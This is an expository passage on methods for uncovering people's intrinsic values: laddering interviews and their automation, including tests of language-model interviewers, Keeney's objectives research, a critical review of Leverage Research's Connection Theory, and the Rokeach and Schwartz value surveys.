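Laddering assumes that people's reasons run in one direction, from concrete means to abstract ends. An interviewer who only asks "why is that important?" will tend to get answers in that order. Someone who says that A helps with B is not asked whether B also helps with A, so van Rekom and Wierenga (2002), in *Means-End Relations*, suspected that the method itself produces much of the hierarchy that researchers report.

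They pointed out that two-way links had appeared in earlier studies anyway. In a weight-loss study by Pieters and colleagues, people said almost as often that a better appearance led to self-esteem as the reverse. The study also found a loop connecting self-esteem, confidence and achievement.

In *On the hierarchical nature of means-end relationships in laddering data*, van Rekom and Wierenga (2007) used two sets of data to test the assumption that these relationships form a hierarchy. People who said that A was a means to B were also likely to say that B was a means to A. When this happens, van Rekom and Wierenga recommend drawing a network and looking for the most central ideas, rather than the ones at the top.

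Some of these two-way links are probably real. Several Ugandan farmers wanted to expand their farms to earn more money, and farmers commonly invest their profits in expanding. But people may also take "is a means to" to mean "goes with", and report which ideas they associate. In that case, a ladder would show those associations, but not which things a person wants for the sake of others.

Neither explanation implies that people lack intrinsic values, since a loop can contain something a person values for itself. But both make it risky to assume that the last answer is the intrinsic value. If an interviewer had begun by asking the people losing weight why self-esteem mattered to them, some of their ladders might have ended in appearance.

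The theory of levels also affects when the interview stops. Interviewers who follow the manual have to classify each answer as an attribute, a consequence or a value while the respondent is talking. They can stop at "self-esteem", which counts as a value, but they have to keep asking after "I just like it". This favours abstract and respectable answers over concrete ones, even though a person can value a particular garden or the taste of truffles for its own sake.

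Reynolds and Gutman also report evidence for being cautious about what respondents say. They describe a statistical method that compares people's preferences between brands with the items on their ladders. It showed that people were not particularly good at recognising which of their own reasons best distinguished the brands, or how abstract those reasons were.

Korenini designed a version of laddering to catch some errors during the interview. The respondent rates several examples on each construct, and a computer program checks whether the ratings fit her ladder. Suppose she says that wealth leads to expensive clothes, but rates a wealthy acquaintance as cheaply dressed. The interviewer asks about the mismatch and may learn that she also takes stinginess into account. Korenini compares an incomplete ladder to a description of safe driving that mentions only checking the rear-view mirror.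 The ratings can reveal a missing reason or a change of subject, but even a perfectly consistent ladder could end before it reaches an intrinsic value.

### Automated interviewers

Laddering needs trained interviewers and takes a long time, so researchers have tried to automate it. KIT's *New Publication in IJHCS* (2022) describes Ladderbot, a text-based program by Tim Rietz and Alexander Maedche. On average, people who used it gave twice as many answers, and their answers were about 30% longer.

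Longer answers do not necessarily reveal more. *Collecting Qualitative Data at Scale with Large Language Models* (2023) tested three interview chatbots on 399 people; two used language models and the third asked fixed questions. The answers scored well on standard quality measures but rarely contained the specific motives or personal examples that a laddering interviewer needs.

*LadderTeam* (Aithal, Kotz and Mitchell, August 2026) reports a more controlled test, in which four language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, interviewed scripted users about problems with a piece of software. One scripted user was reluctant and another was terse. The user moved on to the next answer if the model's question built on the user's own words, but repeated an unhelpful answer if the question was generic.

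The researchers had written the scripts, so they knew what the last answer should be. Of the 216 interviews, 214 (99.1%) ended with an answer the program accepted as final, but only 175 (81.0%) ended with the correct one. The model typically failed by accepting an intermediate answer as final.

Aithal and colleagues also compared three ways of questioning. Using "5 Whys", which looks for a root cause by repeatedly asking "why?", the models got the right final answer from terse users in 72% of interviews, compared with 83% using a method based on Gutman's three levels. Knowing what kind of answer to look for therefore helped the models avoid stopping too early, although it can also lead an interviewer to reject a true final answer that isn't the expected kind.

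The test measures how often an interviewer stops too soon, which is very hard to measure in interviews with real people because nobody has a script that lists their true last answers. The "values" in the test's scripts were practical requirements for the software, so the test doesn't measure how well language models find intrinsic values.

### Keeney's test and forgotten objectives

The decision analyst Ralph Keeney uses a similar question to help people make decisions. In *Value-Focused Thinking* (1992), he advises them to list everything they want to achieve and to ask of each objective, "Why is that important?" If an objective matters because it helps achieve another, it is a means objective, and the person then asks the same question about the other objective. If it is one of the basic reasons for caring about the decision, it is a fundamental objective.

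The same objective can be a means for one person and fundamental for another. *Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008) gives the example of people choosing a course. Some want to increase their knowledge only to get a pay rise, while others enjoy having the knowledge. For the first group, a higher salary is the fundamental objective.

Keeney's fundamental objectives are ends only within the decision a person is making, so they need not be intrinsic values. Someone choosing a course can stop at "a higher salary" because that is enough for comparing courses, even though she wants the money for something else. Keeney's test therefore has a clearer stopping point than laddering, but it usually stops earlier than a search for intrinsic values should.

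Keeney's test can also only sort the objectives that a person thinks of. Bond and colleagues ran three experiments with business students to find out how many they miss. The students first wrote down every objective that mattered to them in an important decision. They then ticked the relevant objectives on a master list of about 30, and marked which of these matched something they had already written. These are the average numbers of relevant objectives per person:

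| Decision | People | Already written down | Recognised only on the master list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing an MBA (full-time students) | 62 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Choosing an MBA (executive students) | 70 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Choosing a summer internship | 28 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

In each experiment, people missed more than half of the objectives they later called relevant. The students choosing an internship were making a real decision and had spent a week thinking about their objectives before sending in their lists.

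The missing objectives were often important to the students. Among the full-time students, 71% had missed at least one of their own top five objectives, and 10% had missed the most important one. The executive students ranked their objectives about a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had thought of themselves. In this group, 79% had missed at least one of their top five, and 35% had missed the most important one.

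The master list may have put ideas into people's heads. Bond and colleagues partly addressed this in the internship experiment by adding an objective that nobody had mentioned, mentoring other employees. On a scale from 1 to 9, students rated it 2.9 on average, compared with 6.8 for the objectives they had recognised on the list and 7.4 for those they had written down. So they weren't rating everything highly, although a single decoy is a limited check. The matching may also have made people look better at listing their own objectives than they were, because some students counted very loose matches. One matched "provides an enjoyable environment" to making good networking contacts.

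Keeney saw the same problem when he interviewed 12 executives about the aims of Seagate Software, a company that Seagate had formed by buying about a dozen others. He prompted them with categories such as customers and shareholders, then sent them written lists to correct. Together they produced 39 specific objectives, and they agreed that the full list represented the company's aims. On average, each executive had mentioned only 14 of them (36%).

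These experiments did not separate means from ends, so people who miss half of their objectives do not necessarily miss half of their intrinsic values. A student who lists job offers but forgets networking contacts may still reach the same end, since "why" questions about either could lead to it. But a student who lists only career objectives, and forgets that she wants to be near her family, could answer every "why" question without mentioning them. An interviewer who starts only from the objectives that come to a person's mind is therefore likely to miss some values.

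Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the generation of decision objectives*, found that people listed more objectives, with no loss of quality, when they saw the names of relevant categories. Challenging them to do better also worked if it came with a warning that they had missed important objectives. Sample objectives helped less. A laddering interviewer could use such prompts before asking the first "why?"

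### What a last answer can mean

The last answer from the woman in the snack study was self-esteem, which may be one of her intrinsic values. But she may also have stopped there because self-esteem is an acceptable thing to tell a stranger. She might have found it harder to say that she was afraid of being alone. Reynolds and Gutman warn that people often give superficial answers on sensitive topics to avoid thinking about their real reasons.

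A respondent may also be tired after an hour of similar questions, and may repeat a word that ended an earlier ladder or say "it just is" so that the interviewer will move on.

Even a sincere last answer can name a goal rather than an intrinsic value. *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?* (2026), a plan for a study that will use laddering, notes that "goal" is sometimes a better word than "value" for what the questions end on. For example, a programmer might have nothing to add after "I want to finish this project", but stop caring about the project the day after finishing it.

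Repeating the interview on another day, from a different starting point, would help detect fatigue, since a person may have more to say when she is rested. It is less useful for detecting answers she gives because they are socially acceptable, since she may give them every time. A stable answer therefore isn't necessarily an intrinsic value. A private written interview might help, because she would have less reason to worry about what the interviewer thought of her.

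The interviewer can also apply the screening-off test to the last answer. In the snack study, the interviewer would ask the woman whether she would still want self-esteem if it didn't change how she felt day to day or how other people treated her. If she said no, the interviewer could ask which of those effects she cared about and continue from there.

The same question is worth asking lower down the ladder, because people can value a thing both for itself and for what it leads to. The interviewer could ask the woman whether she would still want a better figure if it did nothing for her self-esteem.

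## Connection Theory, which explains action by fixed basic goals

In 2008, Geoff Anders devised Connection Theory, which explains people's actions as attempts to achieve "basic goals", the goals at the end of their chains of reasons. According to the theory, these goals never change. Laddering does not require that assumption, since an interviewer can record "self-esteem" as a woman's last answer without claiming that she will always want it. Anders later founded Leverage Research, a private institute whose researchers worked on the theory until 2019. In a draft history and FAQ, Leverage Research (2023) describes Connection Theory as a theory of belief and action that can guide introspection and predict what will change a person's behaviour.

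### The six rules

In Leverage Research's *Summary of Leverage Introspection Research* (2024), Anders gives six rules, which he thinks describe most of the human mind and perhaps all of it:

1. A person's beliefs change so as to explain her sensations. They come to fit together more neatly, but only locally and only where she pays attention.
2. She always believes that she will get what her basic goals aim at.
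3. Her basic goals do not change.
4. She has exactly those concepts that her beliefs contain.
5. She acts in accordance with what she believes will happen.
6. Her intention is part of what she is attending to.

The third rule, that basic goals never change, conflicts with Allport's account of how means become ends. Under this rule, the banker in Allport's example must still want the sea as a means to something he wanted before he first sailed.

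The second rule, about optimism, is even more surprising. Suppose a student's basic goal is to be accepted by other people, and she believes she can achieve it only through a career as a violinist. Her teachers tell her that she isn't good enough. Their verdict would explain her failed auditions, so by the first rule she should believe it. But then she would have to conclude that nobody will ever accept her, which contradicts the second rule. The theory therefore predicts that she will find some reason to dismiss her teachers. If a friend first persuades her that people would accept her even if she weren't a violinist, she can believe the teachers and give up the violin.

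Anders calls this source of irrational belief "constraint". People can also hold irrational beliefs because they fit new evidence to nearby beliefs without revising the whole system, or because they never attend to the evidence.

None of the rules specifies how many basic goals a person has or whether everyone has the same ones. Anders expects some future researchers to conclude quickly that all people share a single basic goal, and others to wait for more evidence.

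### Making a chart

Leverage's researchers looked for basic goals by "charting", an interview that resembles laddering but tries to cover everything a person regularly does. It has five stages:

1. The researcher asks "What is an action you take?" and keeps asking for more.
2. For each action, the researcher asks "What is good about that?", then asks the same about each answer until the chain ends. "What else is good about that?" brings out further reasons.
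3. The researcher asks what the person believes she can't do, with questions such as "Do you have the ability to do that?"
4. The researcher checks the answers by repeating questions and using thought experiments.
5. The researcher predicts how a change in one belief would change what she does, gives her information that should change it, and watches what happens.

Anders mentions going to professional conferences as the kind of action a chart might explain. Suppose one man's chain runs:

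conferences → contacts in his field → their respect → acceptance

The researcher asks the man whether he could find acceptance closer to home, say by getting to know his neighbours. He says he couldn't, because he is dull company. Leverage's researchers called the first kind of chain "white" and a chain of things a person believes are beyond him "gray", after the colours of the boxes they drew. The gray chain explains why this man seeks acceptance so indirectly. If the chart is right and he comes to believe that his neighbours enjoy his company, he should go to fewer conferences. If he goes just as often, he may have another reason, or he may not really have changed his mind.

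This last stage gives charting an advantage over ordinary laddering, because a researcher can check the chart against what the person later does. Anders considers a successful prediction the best evidence that a chart is correct.

From 2014 the researchers also used "belief reporting" to separate what people believed from what they merely endorsed. The person resolves to tell the truth, then says a sentence aloud, and often its opposite. A man might say "My neighbours like me" and then "My neighbours don't like me". If he says the first smoothly and it feels right, but he hesitates or shrugs at the second, the researcher concludes that he believes the first. But he might also hesitate out of embarrassment, or a sentence might feel right because he wishes it were true.

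A finished chart had between 150 and 950 nodes (the boxes in the diagram). Charting one person originally took about 40 hours, though the researchers later produced reasonably complete charts in a few hours. Even a complete chart covered only what the person could bring to mind in conversation, because the researchers found the rest of a person's beliefs too vast to map. The number of nodes does not show how many intrinsic values a person has, since a chart also includes actions, instrumental goals and notes on beliefs that seemed odd given the person's evidence.

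### The basic goals they found

In 2012 a psychology undergraduate posted a critique of Connection Theory on LessWrong, an internet forum about rationality. In the discussion that followed, Leverage's main researcher on the theory listed the kinds of basic goals that its charts had found so far:

- relationships with particular people
- membership of a group
- social acceptance
- pleasure
- for some people, an ideal state of the world, such as world peace or universal flourishing

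The researcher added that neither they nor Anders believed all of these were intrinsic. The two might not have had enough experience to find what was beneath them. This matters because the theory depends on knowing where a chain ends. If social acceptance turned out to be a means to safety, a chart that stopped at acceptance would predict the wrong behaviour for someone who had become safe in another way.

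Relationships with particular people are also hard to reconcile with the claim that basic goals never change. A woman who has a son at thirty cannot have had a goal about that particular boy when she was ten. So either she gained a basic goal, or her relationship with him is a means to an older, more general one, such as having a loving family. The second option implies that another child could in principle serve the goal equally well, and few parents would accept that description of their love for a son.

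The evidence covers far too short a period to show that basic goals are fixed for life. Anders reports that people's beliefs stayed the same for at least months when their circumstances were stable, and he presumes that many last much longer. The whole research programme ran for about seven years. Researchers would have to chart the same people decades apart, ideally before and after events such as parenthood or religious conversion.

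### Giving up internet news

When a commenter on LessWrong asked for a bold prediction that had succeeded, Anders described one about himself. For at least two years before January 2009, he had procrastinated for one to three hours a day on internet news sites. After making his first chart, he predicted that he would stop if he found another way to learn about the world that did not affect his other intrinsic goods. He specified, for example, that the new method must not change how he gained social acceptance or his relationships with his family. He adopted such a method in January 2009 and stopped procrastinating on the sites.

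According to the chart, he read the news to learn about the world. Once he had another way to do that, and could give up the sites without losing anything else he cared about, he had no reason to keep reading them.

Anders acknowledged that he might just have used willpower. He also had a stake in the result, since reading the news again would have counted against his own theory. The new method may also have been so convenient that anyone would have switched, whatever their basic goals.

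Anders thought psychologists would have predicted no change in his reading. A commenter disagreed, recalling books on hypnotism from childhood that discussed what people gain from a bad habit and how to replace it. A therapist who knew this could have made the same prediction without Connection Theory.

Another weakness is the condition attached to the prediction. Anders said the prediction would have failed if he had kept reading the sites. But he could then have concluded that the condition had not been met, because the new method had disturbed one of his other goals without his noticing. To rule this out, he would have had to decide in advance how to check each part of the condition.

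Even if the chart explained his behaviour correctly, the result supports only the modest claim that he read the news mainly as a means to an end and stopped when he found a better means. The result would be equally likely if his intrinsic values changed every ten years or if he sometimes despaired of achieving them, so the example does not test the theory's two distinctive rules.

### Counting the successes

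Anders made 60 predictions of this kind from two charts, one of himself and one of a friend. According to the LessWrong critique, the results were:

| Result | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Came true | 16 |
| Too difficult to confirm | 5 |
| Failed, because of an error in the chart | 1 |
| Not tested | 38 |

Sixteen predictions succeeded, which is 94% of the 17 with a clear result, 73% of the 22 tested, and 27% of all 60. The importance of the 94% figure depends on how often such predictions would come true without the theory. Assuming the 17 outcomes were independent, at least 16 successes would occur about once in 7,000 attempts if each had an even chance of happening anyway, but almost half the time if each had a 90% chance. Nobody measured the background rate, and the 38 untested predictions may have been harder than the others.

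Anders also claimed that in charts of seven people, he had always been able to explain their beliefs in a way that fitted the theory. An explanation fitted if the person had responded reasonably to evidence, or if she needed the belief to remain confident of achieving her basic goals. This test is too easy to pass, because an inventive researcher could explain either a belief or its opposite. The researcher could say that a man who expects his business to succeed has good evidence or needs to believe it, and that a man who expects his business to fail has good evidence or needs an excuse to stop working.

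### What a controlled test would need

The critique proposed charting more than a dozen people who had no connection with Anders and did not know the theory. This would reduce bias but would not separate the effects of the theory from those of a long conversation about one's goals.

A better experiment would use volunteers who each wanted to change a habit. Two researchers would chart each volunteer separately, to check whether they found the same basic goals, and would write down all their predictions before any volunteer tried to change. A random half of the volunteers would then receive advice based on their own charts. The others would have equally long conversations with a good therapist or coach who did not use the theory. Someone who did not know which group each volunteer was in would record the habit for six months, from computer logs where possible. That person would then report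 every prediction, including those that failed.

If people in the charting group changed more, charting would have some value beyond attention and encouragement. To test the rules themselves, researchers would need predictions that follow only from fixed goals or constant optimism. For example, they could record someone's basic goals while her life was going well, then predict which bad news she would refuse to believe.

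Leverage's main researcher had a similar first step in mind, which was to train people to reliably draw the same charts and make the same predictions from the same data. Large-scale testing would then begin. The researcher agreed that the existing documents did not make a persuasive case and described their evidence as preliminary, from a period when Anders was working alone.

### Objections and replies

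According to the 2012 critique, Connection Theory also conflicts with established science, because brain damage can change what people believe, but the theory's rules mention only sensations, coherence, attention and goals. The researcher replied that the theory did not take the brain into account, and that a second version could add that physical changes to the brain also alter beliefs. This would account for brain damage, but it would mean giving up the idea that the original rules cover every change of belief.

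Another objection was that psychologists have documented many biases that seem unrelated to people's deepest goals. In one well-known result, people offer about as much money to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000. The researcher answered that very few people have a basic goal that depends on how many birds survive. In this view, people donate mainly for social acceptance, and others do not admire a donor a hundred times more for saving a hundred times as many birds.

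That is a plausible account of some donors. But if donations had risen with the number of birds, the researcher could have said that one of the donors' basic goals was an ideal state of the world. To make the explanation testable, the researcher could predict that donations depend more on the number of birds when they are secret, since donors can't gain admiration that way.

Eliezer Yudkowsky recalled asking Anders at a meetup what Connection Theory predicts that existing cognitive science does not. Anders's claim that people come to believe their desires will come true sounded to Yudkowsky like cognitive dissonance, the well-known idea that people change their beliefs to relieve a conflict between them. Anders replied in the discussion that he could not use the theory to make simple predictions about people in general, but could only chart a particular person and predict what would happen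 if that person acted in a certain way.

Several commenters thought charting might be useful even if the theory was wrong. One argued that a detailed model of a particular person should predict his behaviour better than a generic model of humanity, so a chart that predicts well is almost no evidence for the theory's rules. Another thought twelve hours spent clarifying one's goals with an experienced guide sounded valuable, but recommended combining the exercise with mainstream psychology instead of Connection Theory.

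The theory's proponents partly agreed. The main researcher wrote that neither they nor Anders believed the theory was literally true, and that mapping people's beliefs and actions could be valuable even if the theory was false. Another commenter quoted Anders as saying he believed it was false and cared about how useful it was. But Leverage Research reported in its 2024 summary that its researchers had found no violations of the six rules. If the rules are only useful approximations, they should have exceptions, and anyone using a chart would need to know when to expect them.

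### A parent who expects her child to die

Yudkowsky thought he had also offered Anders a counterexample, that mothers can believe their children have cancer, but he did not remember Anders's answer. As it stands, the example is too weak, because a mother can believe her son has cancer and still be sure he will recover.

Suppose instead that a mother's basic goals include a lifelong relationship with her son. His doctors tell her he will die within weeks, and she believes them. She arranges his funeral and does not expect to meet him after death. She now believes she will not achieve one of her basic goals, so the second rule is false.

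A defender of the theory has several possible replies:

- **She does not really believe it.** She may endorse the doctors' opinion while a hidden part of her expects a recovery. Some parents do hold out hope in this way. But belief reporting could count against the reply, if she said "My son will die" without resistance and could not bring herself to say "My son will live".
- **Her basic goal was something else.** Perhaps she wanted to be a loving mother, which she can still be during his last weeks. This may be true of some parents, but a researcher who changes the chart after hearing about her despair is no longer predicting anything.
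- **She expects to achieve the goal in another way.** She may believe that she will meet him in heaven. This reply is not available for a mother who believes that death is the end.

The rule also handles uncertainty poorly. A mother who thinks her son has an even chance of surviving believes neither that he will live nor that he will die. If the rule requires her to be confident that he will live, many frightened parents are counterexamples. If it only requires her not to rule out his survival, it predicts much less, and the violinist could believe everything her teachers said while keeping a faint hope of acceptance.

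It is much easier to believe the weaker claim that people often resist evidence that threatens what they care about most. This would still explain why the student dismisses her teachers, and why offering her another route to acceptance might help, without assuming that people are always optimistic or that their goals never change.

### Later claims and the missing confirmation

In the 2024 summary, Anders writes that previous data could not provide strong enough evidence for claims this new, and he leaves it to future researchers to confirm or refute them. Some of the original data is available in anonymised form, but he thinks new data would be cheaper and more convincing.

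Anders's advice to those researchers would make it hard for them to discover that he is wrong. He says they can choose someone else if a person finds belief reporting difficult, and start with a simpler part of a mind if one part is hard to chart. This is sensible for learning a technique, but it would bias a test of rules that are supposed to apply to everyone. Anders also predicts that a brief examination will show that apparent counterexamples are not real ones. Researchers who relied on this prediction would be open to Feinberg's objection to hedonism.

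Anders also claims that Leverage's researchers learned to read other people's beliefs without speech, at first by touching them and later at a distance. He proposes that people constantly exchange detailed information without words, mostly without noticing. He thinks this could explain meaningful coincidences and the Evil Eye.

A reader touching someone's shoulder might notice tension or a change in breathing, but that would not explain how she could read specific beliefs from far away. The researchers checked these readings partly by asking the person to look inward for the belief, and a suggestible person might find whatever the reader had described. When readers disagreed, the researchers looked for a concept stuck in one reader's attention. Removing it made the readings more alike, but both could still be wrong. In a simple test, the reader would guess from another room which of two opposite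 statements a stranger had privately marked as true. Without any ability, she would be right about half the time.

These claims also cast doubt on the charts. Anders reports that investigators could sometimes change a person's belief reports just by changing their own intentions. Most likely, people were responding to the investigator's tone or expression. If so, a researcher who expected a chain to end in acceptance might have helped lead the person to that answer. The same influence could affect the reports used to check whether a belief had changed.

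Anyone who repeats the research would also have to protect the participants. Anders warns that learning to read others in this way can be deeply disturbing. Morris's *Crying Through the Walls*, a hostile commentary on a 2026 history of Leverage, recounts that one recruit heard screaming and crying from psychology sessions and that another had headaches and crippling anxiety after experiments with "bodywork". These accounts concern the wider programme and do not show that charting alone causes harm.

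### Goal factoring

The Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning, teaches a simpler exercise called goal factoring. Anders taught it at some of the workshops. In goal factoring, a person works alone on one part of her life, whereas charting requires a guide who tries to catalogue all her goals over many hours.

A person chooses an activity, lists the goals it serves, and looks for better ways to achieve each one. She then imagines achieving all of them without the activity and asks herself whether she would happily give it up. If she is reluctant, she may have left a goal off the list, or she may value the activity for its own sake.

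Someone who wanted to stop reading internet news could use the exercise as follows:

| What the news provides | Another way to get it |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of important events | A weekly magazine |
| A rest from work | A short walk |
| Something to discuss with her family | A book they are all reading |

If she would still miss the sites, she might realise that she also reads them to avoid a task she fears. She could then deal with that fear before trying to give up the news.

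Goal factoring is a poor way to find intrinsic values, because someone can stop at a goal such as having something to discuss with her family without asking why she wants it. This is an advantage when she is trying to change a habit, since she does not need to know whether conversation is a basic goal or a means to acceptance. Anders could have used the exercise to reach the same plan for giving up the news even if his basic goals were neither few nor fixed.

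## Value questionnaires and the short lists they produce

Researchers who use value questionnaires show everyone the same list of possible values and ask how important each one is, which lets them compare thousands of people. Laddering and charting instead begin with something a person already prefers or does, and charting can take many hours. Several questionnaire researchers have concluded that a short list covers what people basically want, but their lists run from four entries to more than forty.

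### Rokeach's 36 values

The American social psychologist Milton Rokeach published his Value Survey in 1973. It has two lists of 18 values each. "Terminal" values are desired end states, such as true friendship, freedom, a comfortable life and a world at peace. "Instrumental" values are ways of behaving, such as being honest, ambitious, polite or forgiving. Respondents rank the values in each list by their importance as guiding principles in their lives. They rank the two lists separately, so they never have to choose between, say, honesty and friendship.

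Schwartz (1994) writes in *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?* that Rokeach aimed for wide coverage because he had no theory of what kinds of values there are. Rokeach collected values from the academic literature, interviews with people in Michigan and words for personality traits. He then shortened the list by keeping the values that differed most in meaning and whose importance to people was least correlated.

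After analysing the results, Rokeach doubted that anyone could reduce the 36 values to a smaller number of factors, the underlying dimensions that account for groups of related answers. But his selection method had made this outcome likely, because if people who cared about one value also tended to care about another, he had a reason to drop one of the two.

Other psychologists have tried to shorten the lists anyway, but they haven't agreed on a result. Crosby and colleagues (1990), whose analysis Schwartz considers the most rigorous, found support for grouping the questionnaire's 36 values into seven dimensions, three for the instrumental values and four for the terminal ones.

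### Schwartz's circle

Shalom Schwartz started from a theory instead. He defines values as desirable goals that apply across many situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in a person's life. On this definition, security and independence are values but thirst is not. He reasoned that every society has to meet people's biological needs, coordinate what they do and keep its groups running. People express these requirements as goals they can talk about, and Schwartz derived ten types of value from them:

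| Value | Goal | Examples from the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Wealth, authority |
| Achievement | Personal success by society's standards | Ambitious, capable |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Pleasure, enjoying life |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Daring, a varied life |
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Creativity, freedom |
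| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | Equality, social justice |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one knows well | Helpful, forgiving |
| Tradition | Commitment to the customs of a culture or religion | Devout, humble |
| Conformity | Not upsetting others or breaking social rules | Obedient, politeness |
| Security | Safety and stability for oneself and society | Social order, national security |

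The ten values form a circle in roughly this order, with security next to power. Tradition and conformity share one wedge, with tradition on the outside. Neighbouring values have something in common. Power and achievement, for example, both involve social superiority and esteem. Values on opposite sides are hard to pursue together. For example, someone intent on personal success may have little time for people who need help. Schwartz summarises the circle as two contrasts, one between openness to change and conservation, and the other between self-enhancement and concern for others.

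Schwartz also holds that each value blends into the next, so the boundaries between them are partly a matter of convenience. In 2012 he and his colleagues divided the same circle more finely, into 19 values. They split universalism, for example, into concern for people's welfare, care for nature, and tolerance.

### Two questionnaires

The 1994 version of the Schwartz Value Survey contains 56 values, each with a short explanation. Respondents first choose their most and least important values, then rate every value from 7 ("of supreme importance") down to 0 ("not important"), or −1 if it is opposed to their values. Ratings, unlike rankings, allow ties, and they also let people reject a value outright. Schwartz also thinks people seldom weigh their values against one another precisely when they make decisions, so ratings may be closer to how they choose.

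His second questionnaire, the Portrait Values Questionnaire, is less abstract. Respondents read short descriptions of people and rate how similar each person is to them on a six-point scale. One description begins, "It is important to him to be rich." Researchers infer what the respondents value from the people they say they resemble. The original version has 40 descriptions, a short one for large surveys has 21, and the version for the 19 values has 57.

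Neither format shows why someone values a thing. A woman may truthfully say that she is very much like a man described as wanting to be rich, even though she wants money only to pay for her mother's care.

### How ratings become a circle

Schwartz did not ask anyone to arrange values in a circle. He obtained it from the ratings in three steps:

1. For each pair of survey items, he calculated the correlation between people's ratings. A correlation near 1 means that people who rate one item highly also rate the other highly, and one near −1 means that they rate the other low. With 56 items there are 1,540 pairs.
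2. A computer program placed each item as a point on a flat map, so that the higher the correlation between two items, the closer together they were. No flat map can show 1,540 relationships perfectly, so the program looked for the arrangement with the least distortion.
3. Schwartz and other judges checked whether they could draw lines dividing the map into wedges, one for each value. They accepted a region if at least 70% of its items were ones they had expected to express that value.

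For example, "an exciting life" and "a varied life" end up close together, while "detachment" is far from both. The program only places the points, so the researchers decide where one value stops and the next begins.

Researchers usually also "centre" the ratings, by subtracting each person's average rating from all of his or her answers. Some people give high numbers to nearly everything, and Schwartz argues that behaviour depends on how important a value is relative to a person's other values. Here are invented ratings from three people, using only three values:

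| | Benevolence | Security | Power | Average | Centred scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 7 | 6 | 5 | 6 | +1, 0, −1 |
| Oskar | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | +1, 0, −1 |
| Petra | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | −1, 0, +1 |

Nadia and Petra both gave power a 5, but centring shows that it comes last for Nadia and first for Petra. Centring also gives Nadia and Oskar identical scores. That is correct if Oskar cares as much as Nadia and just uses lower numbers, but not if he cares less than she does about all three values.

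Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, argue that a person's average rating can be informative, because someone who gives low ratings throughout may be less guided by values in general. Centring can also change a finding considerably. In a review of 60 studies that they cite, the correlation between valuing power and having an agreeable personality was −0.57 with centred ratings but −0.25 with raw ones. The circle still appears without centring, though it is less perfectly round.

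Centred scores cannot show how many things a person values. They always add up to zero, so someone who values all ten things for their own sake, but not equally, will still get some negative scores. Nadia scored −1 for power but may still value it.

### How well the circle fits

Between 1988 and 1993, Schwartz's collaborators collected answers from 25,863 people in 44 countries, mostly schoolteachers and university students. Schwartz analysed the 97 samples separately and counted how often the ten values appeared as he had predicted:

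| Result | Share of samples |
|---|---|
| All ten values had their own regions | 29% |
| Eight had their own regions and the other two were mixed | 39% |
| All ten had their own regions or shared one with a neighbour | 84% |
| At least eight had their own regions or shared one with a neighbour | 98% |

One of the two broad contrasts appeared in 96 of the 97 samples, and the other in 94. The finer divisions were less reliable: achievement had its own region in 94% of samples, but conformity did in only 60%. Only ten samples matched the predicted order exactly. The fit was somewhat better in Europe and other Western countries than in the Far East and South America. These results are strong evidence for the two contrasts but weaker evidence that there are exactly ten values.

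Schwartz also looked for values he might have missed. Local researchers added their own items in 19 samples, and these formed a new region, for good citizenship, only among Polish teachers. The other additions fell into existing regions, as chastity did into tradition. But every new item must be placed somewhere on the map, and one or two items can hardly form a region by themselves.

Schwartz considered an eleventh value, spirituality, but dropped it because it formed a distinct region in only 42% of samples. That is a good reason to leave it off a list of values that every culture recognises, but a nun may still value closeness to God for its own sake.

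*Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* reports that researchers who later analysed the 21-portrait version in the European Social Survey could separate only seven values and had to merge some neighbours. Even with seven, they could not be confident that differences between countries' averages were meaningful. This short version has only about two portraits per value, which makes fine distinctions harder.

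Some failures seem to come from the questionnaire rather than the theory. *Integrating Turkish Work and Achievement Goals With Schwartz's Human Values* reports that the first survey did not produce the expected structure among Black South African students or Ugandan teachers, but a version with 29 portraits did. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures* (2026) reviewed 34 articles and also found that the portrait questionnaires performed best. Results from China have been inconsistent, so *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* (2025) tested the 57-portrait version there.

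In *Constructing Schwartz values framework using the Rokeach values survey* (2025), Smallenbroek, Leijen and colleagues tried to measure Schwartz's ten values with Rokeach's items, which a representative panel of Dutch people has rated regularly since 2008. Using data from the first 6,768 respondents, they could measure eight of the values, but not power or tradition. They point out that a word such as "freedom" can mean many things, so two people who rate it highly may care about different things.

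Before the analysis, Smallenbroek and colleagues discarded several items as ambiguous or as not being values. These included happiness, the family, self-respect, and love and sexuality. This makes sense for measuring Schwartz's categories, because the Dutch word for happiness also means luck, and love could belong to several categories. But many people would name happiness or their family first if asked what they value for its own sake.

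It is also unclear how much of the circle comes from people's motives and how much from the meanings of the words. Coelho, Hanel and colleagues (2018) asked 1,086 people in Britain and Brazil to judge how similar values were in meaning, for example by sorting them into piles. These judgements produced roughly the same circle as importance ratings do. People may see "obedient" and "politeness" as similar because the same motive lies behind both, but someone who cares about neither could also group them together.

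### Whether terminal values are ends

Schwartz's survey kept Rokeach's division, with 30 values phrased as nouns and 26 as adjectives, to test whether it affected the answers. If people treated the two lists as different kinds of value, the items should have separated on the map, but they did not. Schwartz suspects that earlier signs of separation arose because people used the rating scale differently by the time they reached the second list.

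In a 1989 study that Schwartz cites, Weishut asked 166 Israeli teachers to rate 89 values, including 16 that were worded both as adjectives and as nouns, much as "honest" can become "honesty". The wording made almost no difference to the values' importance ratings or their positions on the map. Schwartz therefore questioned whether the distinction between terminal and instrumental values was worth keeping in research. He noted that people can treat any terminal value as a means to another, and can treat being helpful as an end.

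These results show that Rokeach's two lists do not capture the distinction between means and ends, though people may still make it. A respondent who gives "helpful" a 6 may value helping people for its own sake or only as a way to be liked.

The phrase "guiding principle in my life" does not separate intrinsic values from means, because a means can guide a life too. A refugee might organise her life around security for years, purely for her children's sake. A high rating is therefore evidence that something matters to a person, but not that it is one of her intrinsic values.

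### Reiss's basic desires

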